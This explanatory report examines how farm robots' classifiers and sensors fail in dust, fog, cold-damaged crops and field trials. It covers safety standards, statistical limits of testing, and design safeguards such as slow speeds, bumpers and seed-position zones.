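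For a small test of person detection, someone stood beside the tractor's track at 10, 20 or 30 m from the camera. The researchers chose five images for each distance and level of dust, and ran a detector trained on everyday photographs. They then repeated the test after using a program to remove some of the haze from the images. The program estimates the thickness of the haze from how bright and colourless each part of the image is. The table gives mAP at a required overlap of 0.5.

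| | Light dust | Medium dust | Heavy dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.500 |
| 10 m, haze removed | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.516 |
| 20 m | 0.611 | 0.503 | 0.083 |
| 20 m, haze removed | 0.671 | 0.517 | 0.283 |
| 30 m | 0.820 | 0.541 | 0.104 |
| 30 m, haze removed | 0.834 | 0.610 | 0.222 |

The detector almost completely failed at 20 and 30 m in heavy dust. A tractor at 15 km/h covers 20 m in less than five seconds. Removing haze more than tripled the score at 20 m to 0.283, which is still far too low for a safety system.

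The images labelled "heavy dust" show a person nearly or completely hidden by opaque dust. A human observer might also miss the person in some of them, so by the standard used for chewed cabbages, not all of these images are fair evidence against the detector. That matters little for safety, because a worker inside the cloud is in danger whether or not anyone could have seen them. It may be better for the machine to slow down or stop when dust blocks the camera's view, which requires it to recognise the dust rather than the person.

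The individual figures are rough because the test used only five images per cell, one background and a motionless person. In light dust, the detector did better at 30 m than at 20 m, probably because of the particular images used. The researchers also blew dust off the lens with compressed air, which may not be possible on a working tractor. A harrow throws up most of its dust behind the tractor, so a forward-looking camera will often have a clearer view, unless the wind comes from behind or another machine is working ahead. Buckel and colleagues add that a detector trained on people in dust might do better, in which case removing the dust would help less.

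### Lidar, radar and heat

Other sensors avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on visible colour or daylight. *REDA* (Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 sensor systems outdoors on a farm in Germany, including lidar, radar, stereo cameras and ultrasonic sensors. The comparison used a test stand developed in *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021). The stand moves a child-sized dummy around each sensor and records every six milliseconds whether the sensor reports an object. The dummy is modified to reflect signals as a person does.

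A run starts every three hours, day and night, and also when a weather station detects conditions such as rain or fog. Over 250 days, the stand made more than 6,000 measurements for each sensor. For each run, a program draws the area where the sensor responded and compares it with the area where it was set to respond. It is a dangerous miss if the dummy is inside the set area and the sensor gives no alarm, and a false detection if the sensor gives an alarm while the dummy is outside that area.

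Meltebrink and colleagues give detailed results for one lidar that scans a single flat plane. When fog reduced visibility to less than 200 m, the lidar responded over a much larger area than it should have, and they conclude that it was reacting to the fog as well as to the test dummy. Of the five kinds of weather they compared, fog also reduced the area in which the lidar detected the dummy every time by the most. A false detection is safer than a miss, but a grower whose machine stops every foggy morning will be tempted to make the sensor less sensitive.

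The area in which the lidar responded matched the intended area better when its reaction time was set to 80 milliseconds than when it was set to 320. The dummy moved at up to 2.3 metres per second, so it could travel 74 cm in 320 milliseconds but only 18 cm in 80.

In another example, a radar and a stereo camera each detected the dummy over a total of 20 square metres. The program scored each area for roundness, with a circle scoring 1. The camera's area was in one piece and scored 0.82. The radar's was in several pieces, with gaps where it missed the dummy, and scored 0.16. These are single measurements chosen to illustrate the method, so they don't show that stereo cameras are generally better than radar.

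This comparison did not test radar's advantage in detecting objects through vegetation, where a camera or lidar may have no clear view of a worker. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a survey of orchard robots, reports a suggestion to use radar for this purpose. It also describes an autonomous tractor with a lidar at the front, a stereo camera, and a bumper as a backup. The tractor had blind spots to the sides and rear, and below the forward sensors. Another robot used the same lidar for every detection channel, so a lidar failure could affect them all.

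Combining sensors helps only if they fail in different conditions. According to *A Survey of Environmental Perception for Unmanned Ground Agricultural Machinery*, cameras supply detail about what an object is but are sensitive to changes in light, while radar gives stable distance measurements in almost any light but little information about what the object is. The survey presents a farm vehicle by Lv and colleagues, which processes radar and camera data together, as a demonstration that the combination is feasible.

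Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) explains that they are attractive for finding people because people often contrast strongly with natural backgrounds, especially in shade or poor light. The contrast should be weakest on a hot afternoon, when sunlit soil can be as warm as skin. The paper is a proof of concept for forests and used a smartphone with a small built-in thermal camera. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a farm machine in 2025 or 2026.

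Another approach is to treat anything abnormal as an obstacle, without trying to recognise people specifically. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) describes a weeding rover whose detector works this way, after training on 5,400 images of rapeseed fields without obstacles. In principle, it can detect a person in any posture or clothing. The researchers tested the rover in rapeseed and in maize, a crop missing from the training images. Most of the obstacles were things like tarpaulins, fence posts and hoses, and people appeared only occasionally, so good results would be weak evidence that the rover can detect people. Such a detector could also raise false alarms when the crop itself looks abnormal, for instance after a cold night has turned it purple.

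### What do standards and laws require?

ISO 25119 is the main standard for the safety-related parts of control systems on farm machinery. It is a *functional safety* standard, so it covers faults, such as a broken wire or a software error, and how reliably the machine must remain safe despite them. A camera may miss a worker in dust even when every part works as designed, because the image isn't good enough for the detector.

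Meltebrink and colleagues therefore argue that standards of this type are no longer enough. A sensor can meet them and still be unsafe, because they don't establish whether it can detect a person in the conditions where it will work. By 2022, the car industry had begun to address this under the name "safety of the intended functionality", and sensor manufacturers had their own specification, IEC TS 62998-1, but the researchers knew of no equivalent for farm machinery.

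ISO has since published ISO 18497:2024, a four-part standard for partly automated and autonomous farm machines. One part covers systems that protect people and other obstacles, and another covers how to verify and validate a machine's safety. Manufacturers often use standards like this to show that they have met legal requirements, though the standards themselves aren't laws.

ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) is a more specific procedure. ARRNet, the UK's Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network, published it in September 2025 as part of a demonstration of how to test farm robots. A robot must first pass an offline test of detection and tracking. It then stands still on a path 10 to 20 m long while people, dummies and objects such as trolleys appear in front of it. An observer notes whether the robot signals each one, and the score is

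detection rate = successful detections / total trials

The testers vary the distance, angle, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. The people wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing, and some carry a tray or a box. Robots that pass can go on to separate tests of stopping and collision avoidance.

These variations cover some natural changes in appearance, but the permitted conditions exclude many of the difficult ones. The ground must be firm and dry, and the temperature must be between 10 and 30 °C. For robots that use cameras, the light must be between 100 and 1,000 lux. Direct sunlight is around 100,000 lux, so the test leaves out the conditions that caused trouble when Beldek and colleagues photographed oranges. ARRNet took the limits for light and ground from a standard for service robots. The procedure doesn't mention dust, fog or rain, or people who are crouching or lying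 down. Its standing dummy is 1.6 to 1.8 m tall and its human volunteers are adults, while the German test stand uses a child-sized dummy.

ARRNet also sets no pass mark and no minimum number of trials. A minimum matters because a perfect score in a short test is weak evidence. If a robot detects the person in 20 out of 20 trials, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. Showing that the rate is at least 99% would take about 300 trials without a miss, and the result would apply only to the conditions in those trials.

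European law sets a more general requirement. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces an older directive in January 2027. As adopted, it requires autonomous mobile machinery to work inside a protected zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. It doesn't list the light, weather or seasons in which a manufacturer must test the devices.

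In 2024, California's farm safety rules required an operator at the controls of self-propelled equipment in motion, with a narrow exception for slow machines that follow furrows. This requirement makes workers' safety less dependent on a classifier, but conditions still matter because dust also reduces a driver's view.

Of these requirements, only ARRNet's specifies a test that varies how people look. Its developers could extend the test with little new equipment, since the procedure already records a detection rate for each scenario. Testers could add a crouching dummy among the trees, then repeat the same positions in direct sun, behind a passing harrow and after the leaves have fallen.

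## What do classifier errors mean for the reliability of the whole machine?

If a robot misses a weed, the weed keeps growing, but the robot can remove it on a later pass. It can't restore a crop plant that it mistook for a weed and removed. Accuracy gives both errors equal weight, so it is a poor guide to how much damage a machine will do.

Suppose losing a sugar beet costs a grower five times as much as leaving a weed, and let p be the probability that a plant is a beet. The expected cost is 5p for destroying the plant and 1 − p for sparing it. The robot should therefore destroy the plant only if 5p < 1 − p, or p < 1/6 (about 0.17).

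A rule like this would have saved the cold maize in the toy example. The colour-heavy classifier gave p(crop) values of 0.45 for a purple seedling, 0.27 for one that was also chewed, and 0.20 for an intact one with no green left. A robot with a threshold of 0.5 would destroy all three, and lowering the threshold to 1/6 would spare them. But the lower threshold also spares a weed with a greenness of 0.5 and a shape value of 0.2, for which p(crop) is 0.35. The rule also relies on well-calibrated probabilities, and calibration often gets worse when the images change.

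Lottes, Höferlin and colleagues, in *Effective Vision-Based Classification for Separating Sugar Beets and Weeds for Precision Farming*, measured this trade-off with a Bosch field robot near Stuttgart. The camera pointed straight down under a curtain that blocked daylight and recorded near-infrared light as well as colour. A random forest estimated the probability that each plant, or part of one, was beet. The first two columns of the table give the results at different thresholds. The third is a calculation for a hectare with 100,000 beets and 200,000 weeds, which assumes that shares of leaf area also apply to whole plants.

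| Beet area labelled as weed | Weed area recognised | Extra weeds removed per extra beet lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | – |
| 0.5% | 88% | 30 |
| 1% | 91% | 12 |
| 2.5% | 92% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 93% | 0.8 |

If losing one beet is as bad as leaving five weeds, the grower should accept losing 1% of the beets but not 2.5%, because beyond 1% the machine removes only about one more weed for each extra beet lost.

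These results come from a classifier trained and tested on images of one field on one date, where its best accuracy was 96%. Accuracy on those images fell to 92% when the team instead trained the classifier on images taken a week earlier. In another field, with younger beets and different weeds, the better version of the system labelled 17% of the beet area as weed. Lottes and colleagues judged this good enough for selective spraying but probably not for mechanical removal. The same error rate can be acceptable for one tool but not for another, because a beet may survive a herbicide it tolerates but not a blade. The system dates from about 2016, so current systems may have different error rates.

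### How many crop plants do robots destroy?

*A comparison of seven innovative robotic weeding systems and reference herbicide strategies*, by Gerhards, Risser and colleagues, reports trials at two German research stations in 2021 and 2022. *A comparative applied analysis of six robotic-assisted weeding systems in sugar beets*, by Kimmel, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), reports tests from 2024 in dry, crusted soil with many weeds. The table shows the crop losses for robots that hoe between the plants within a row, where mistakes matter most.

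| Robot and trial | How it locates the crop | Crop plants lost |
|---|---|---|
| Farming Revolution W4, beets, 2021 | Classifier | 39.5% |
| KULT-iSelect, beets, 2022 | Classifier | 0% |
| Farming GT, beets, 2024 | Classifier | 5.5% |
| FarmDroid FD20, beets, 2022 | Recorded seed positions | About 1% |
| FarmDroid FD20, oilseed rape, 2021 | Recorded seed positions | 31% or 40.4% |

The last row has two values because the text and a table in the paper disagree.

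The W4's beet losses are the closest real case to the purple maize. A frost that ended 28 days after sowing had cut the stand from 10 beets per square metre to 5.6. The robot made its first pass two days later, and after three passes only 3.4 per square metre were left. Every plot had the same frost, so the cold alone can't explain the extra loss. Gerhards and colleagues suspect that the classifier mistook beets for weeds, because such networks often have trouble with very young plants. They don't link the mistakes to the frost, but the leaves may well have looked unusual so soon after it. The robot's cameras recorded red and infrared light, so a change in leaf shape may have mattered more than a loss of green.

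A dead crop plant doesn't prove that a classifier made an error. The FD20 destroyed a large share of the oilseed rape, although it doesn't recognise plants. It records where it sows each seed and hoes around those positions. A hoe can kill a plant because the steering is imprecise, the seed has moved or soil has buried the seedling. Kimmel and colleagues attribute most of the Farming GT's losses to crusted soil, not to misclassification. Neither paper reports how the classifier had labelled the plants that died. If the robots had stored each label with the plant's position, the researchers could have separated misclassification from the other causes.

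### Bad days

A loss averaged over a trial or a season can hide large differences between days. Suppose that a robot mislabels 1% of crop plants on 95% of its working days, and 15% on the other 5%, when cold has changed the crop. Its average error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 15% = 1.7%

In a field of 50,000 plants, the robot destroys 500 on an ordinary day and 7,500 on a bad one. The average error rate of 1.7% corresponds to 850 plants. Planning for that average would work if each plant had an independent 1.7% chance of being mislabelled, because the total would then nearly always lie between about 790 and 910. Here, it would leave a grower unprepared for a bad day.

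Losing 7,500 plants from one field is usually worse than losing 500 from each of 15 fields. Beets beside a single gap can partly fill it by growing larger, but they can't fill a bare stretch of row.

If each of the 20 working days in a spring independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But cold spells often last several days, so one grower may have four bad days in a row while another has none for years. A test in a mild spring would miss the problem.

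The same cold night can also affect many farms. If a manufacturer has installed the same classifier in 100 robots across one region, all of them may begin destroying seedlings on the same morning. A hundred human weeders are unlikely to all misjudge the same crop in the same way.

### Does a second look help?

Photographing a plant or a person several times gives a machine less protection against mistakes when the same feature causes the error in each frame. If a detector misses a worker in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But a worker in a brown jacket in front of bare branches wears the same jacket in every frame. If the jacket caused the first miss, it will probably cause the next four too, and the chance of missing the worker in all five frames stays near 10%.

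Many real cases fall between these extremes. Let h be the share of workers whom the detector misses in every frame because of a lasting cause, and let q be its miss rate per frame for everyone else. The chance of n misses in a row is then

P = h + (1 − h) · qⁿ

In each row of the next table, the detector misses 10% of workers in a single frame.

| Share of workers missed in every frame (h) | Chance of missing a worker in all five frames |
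|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 9% | 9.0% |

Even if a lasting cause accounts for only a tenth of the misses, five misses in a row are 1,000 times as likely as they would be if misses were independent. Developers can check for this by measuring how often a miss is followed by another. This would happen 10% of the time with independent misses, but it happens about 90% of the time in the last row.

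Weeding machines seem to benefit little from repeated pictures, judging by the speeds and frame rates that Kimmel and colleagues list. The Farming GT took ten frames per second at 0.5 km/h, so it moved only 1.4 cm between frames. It probably photographed each beet many times, but in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. The ARA, a spot sprayer, took one frame per second at 7.2 km/h and moved 2 m between frames, so it may have photographed many plants only once.

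Pictures taken on different days differ more, and growers often send a robot over the same field several times. Repeated passes help against weeds, because the robot only has to recognise each weed once. If it misses 20% of them on each pass, and the misses are independent, only 0.8% survive three passes. But the robot has to recognise a beet on every pass, so if it destroys 2% of the remaining beets each time, it has destroyed 5.9% after three passes.

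### What can 300 trials prove?

If a machine fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. But if only 15 of those trials used cold-damaged plants, the bound for such plants is 18%, so a robot that destroys nearly one in five of them could still have passed every trial.

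Trials in the same field are rarely independent. Suppose that the 300 plants came from ten fields, 30 from each, and that the correlation between the results for two plants in the same field is 0.2. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent trials:

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) = 44

The upper bound then rises from 1% to about 7%. Testing plants in more fields would lower the bound more effectively than testing more plants in the same ten.

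An *operational profile* describes the conditions in which people will use a system and how often each occurs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) takes the idea from software engineering, citing Musa (1993), and argues that a reliability estimate for a classifier should combine this profile with evidence about robustness. The researchers knew of no earlier model designed to use both. Their model partly builds on partition testing, in which engineers divide the possible inputs into groups and test each group.

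In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use and adds up the results:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Suppose a robot's error rate is 1% on normal days and 15% on days when the crop is cold-damaged. On a farm where the crop is cold-damaged on 5% of working days, the overall error rate is 1.7%. In a colder valley where the figure is 20%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15%, or 3.8%. A supplier who advertised 1.7% would mislead growers in the valley, even though the classifier is the same.

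The profile is also useful for deciding how to divide a test. The next table compares two ways to use 300 trials, assuming no failures. The last two columns are rough because they combine two separate bounds.

| Trials on ordinary plants + cold-damaged plants | Bound, ordinary | Bound, cold-damaged | Overall, 5% cold days | Overall, 20% cold days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 + 15 | 1.0% | 18.1% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
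| 150 + 150 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first row shows the results of a test that matches normal use. An equal split hardly changes the overall bound for the milder farm but lowers the bound for cold-damaged plants from 18.1% to 2.0%. For the same number of trials, the equal split is a much better test, though it requires finding or growing 150 cold-damaged plants.

A developer has to consider how much harm a failure would cause in each condition, as well as how often the condition occurs. If thick dust surrounds a tractor for 0.1% of its working time and its detector misses everyone during that time, the dust adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate, but one of those misses could kill someone. If nobody thought to include a condition in the profile, its weight is zero, however often it occurs in the field.

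### From a bad image score to a bad drive

A machine can misread an image and still act correctly. If the classifier mistakes one weed species for another, the weed may get the same spray. But a small steering error repeated over many frames can take a vehicle off the road. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, measured both errors in reading images and errors in driving. They collected 38 ways of altering images from earlier research and kept the 32 that still left a valid driving scene. They set five levels of strength for each, the strongest being the last at which they could still understand the picture.

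The image-level tests ran SegFormer, a segmentation network, on street scenes. The system-level tests used DAVE-2, which turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten roads in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, at each level of strength, for a total of 50 drives per alteration. The table gives SegFormer's average overlap score (from 0 to 1) and the percentage of drives that DAVE-2 completed.

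| Alteration | SegFormer's overlap score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright or dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96 | 100 |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100 | 98 |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24 | 82 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54 | 90 |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30 | 96 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90 | 52 |

Snow hardly lowered the overlap score, but the car in Udacity failed to complete 70% of its drives in snow. Impulse noise gave one of the lowest overlap scores but caused almost no failed drives. Poisson noise and false colour had the same overlap score, yet the car completed every drive with one and only 24% of them with the other.

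This comparison can't establish that image scores fail to predict machine failures, because SegFormer never drove the car and the two networks differ in design, training images and task. DAVE-2 may be more sensitive to snow than SegFormer is. A stronger test would measure DAVE-2's steering errors on altered recorded images and then let it drive with the same alterations. However, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found tests on recorded images inadequate for revealing failures of the whole system.

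Snow caused 35 failures in the Udacity simulator and two in the Donkey Car simulator, although the network design and the alterations were the same. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the likely reason is that Udacity simulates wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the car's new position directly from the commands. However, they trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, so the networks were not identical.

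A completion rate also does not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. In Donkey Car, stronger colour saturation led to 27 failed drives, all because the car ran out of time. In Udacity, snow led to 35 failures, all because the car left the road. For a farm robot, a completion rate would likewise count stopping in the row the same as driving through the crop.

Improving the network can have side effects that its score on images doesn't show. After further training on altered images, DAVE-2 left the road on 6 test roads in simulated fog, down from 12. In clear conditions, it also completed more drives, but its average jitter, a measure of unsteady steering, rose from 2.3% to 5.2%. On a tractor, unsteady steering could push a hoe into the crop even if the classifier labelled every plant correctly.

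### How can a machine tolerate a weak classifier?

Slow speed reduces several risks. The ARA's camera was 1 m ahead of its nozzles, so at 7.2 km/h the machine had half a second to process a picture and open the right nozzle. At that speed, a delay of 0.05 seconds shifts the spray by 10 cm, more than the 6 cm width of the spot. At the Farming GT's 0.5 km/h, the same delay shifts the tool by 7 mm. The Farming GT also buried only 4% of the beets, which Kimmel and colleagues attribute to its low speed.

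A slow machine also does less damage before somebody notices a fault:

plants lost = plants treated per hour × error rate × hours until someone stops the machine

A robot that works a 3 m width at 0.5 km/h covers 0.15 hectares an hour. At 106,000 beets per hectare, the density in the 2024 trials, it treats about 16,000 beets an hour. If it mislabels 15% of them as weeds and the grower stops it after 15 minutes, it will have destroyed about 600. With the same error rate, a hoeing robot as fast and wide as the ARA would destroy about 17,000 in that time.

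Human checks work only if they are frequent enough. When Gerhards and colleagues calculated labour costs, they assumed that one person supervises five robots, because EU rules still required human supervision. If that person spends ten minutes with each robot in turn, 40 minutes pass between visits, and the slow robot can destroy about 1,600 beets in that time. Hourly checks may be good enough for a beet field, but they can't protect a worker from a moving tractor.

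Physical protection doesn't depend on recognising the person. A cover over the blades works as well in dust or fog as in clear air, and a bumper can stop a machine that touches someone. The bumper's protection also depends on the machine's speed. If the machine needs half a second to stop and doesn't slow down until the end, it travels 7 cm at 0.5 km/h and 1 m at 7.2 km/h. A bumper that can give way by 10 cm would be enough only at the lower speed.

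For crops, the equivalent of a guard is a safety zone around each plant that the tool never enters. Palva, Kaila and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Performance of a Field Weeding Location-Based Robot Using YOLOv8*, tested an FD20 weeding robot on a two-hectare beet field in Finland. It drove at no more than 0.7 km/h and left 4 cm unhoed in front of each plant and 5 cm behind it. A detector counted the plants afterwards but didn't guide the hoes, so a change in the beets' appearance after a cold night couldn't have misled the robot about where they were.

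The robot left about half as many weeds as grew on the untreated area, but about three times as many as herbicide did. The beets were 18 cm apart, so the safety distance around them left half of every row unweeded. Palva and colleagues point out that the surviving weeds, those close to the beets, are the most harmful. In the trials by Gerhards and colleagues, the same type of robot kept a zone of only 3 cm around each plant, which left a sixth of the row untouched, and it removed 94% of the weeds in beets. However, a smaller zone leaves less room for steering errors.

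Combining a classifier with recorded seed positions could protect the crop better than either does alone, because the two checks have different causes of failure, unlike five frames of the same purple leaf. Suppose the robot removes a plant only if the classifier labels it a weed and it stands outside every safety zone. On a bad day, the classifier mislabels 15% of the crop. If 2% of the crop plants stand outside their zones, and cold has no effect on which ones, the robot destroys 15% × 2%, or 0.3%, of the crop. In the field of 50,000 plants, that is 150 plants, compared with 7,500 using the classifier alone.

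Lottes and colleagues used crop spacing only as additional information for the classifier. This raised accuracy in the new field by nine percentage points for the version that classified small patches and by three for the version that classified whole plants.

A fallback mode can help too, but only if something triggers it. The W4 was designed to hoe only between the rows, not within them, when it couldn't identify the rows. It still destroyed almost 40% of the beets. Identifying a row doesn't require identifying every plant in it, so if misclassification caused the losses, the fallback may never have started.

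These protections can also disappear when a grower changes the settings. In the trials by Gerhards and colleagues, in-row hoeing robots cost €555 to €804 per hectare, compared with €307 to €383 for ordinary spraying, partly because the robots were slow. A ten-hectare field would take the Farming GT about 67 hours at 0.5 km/h and 13 hours at its top speed of 2.5 km/h. If rain is due in two days, a grower has a good reason to choose the higher speed, but the 2024 trials tested the robot only at 0.5 km/h.
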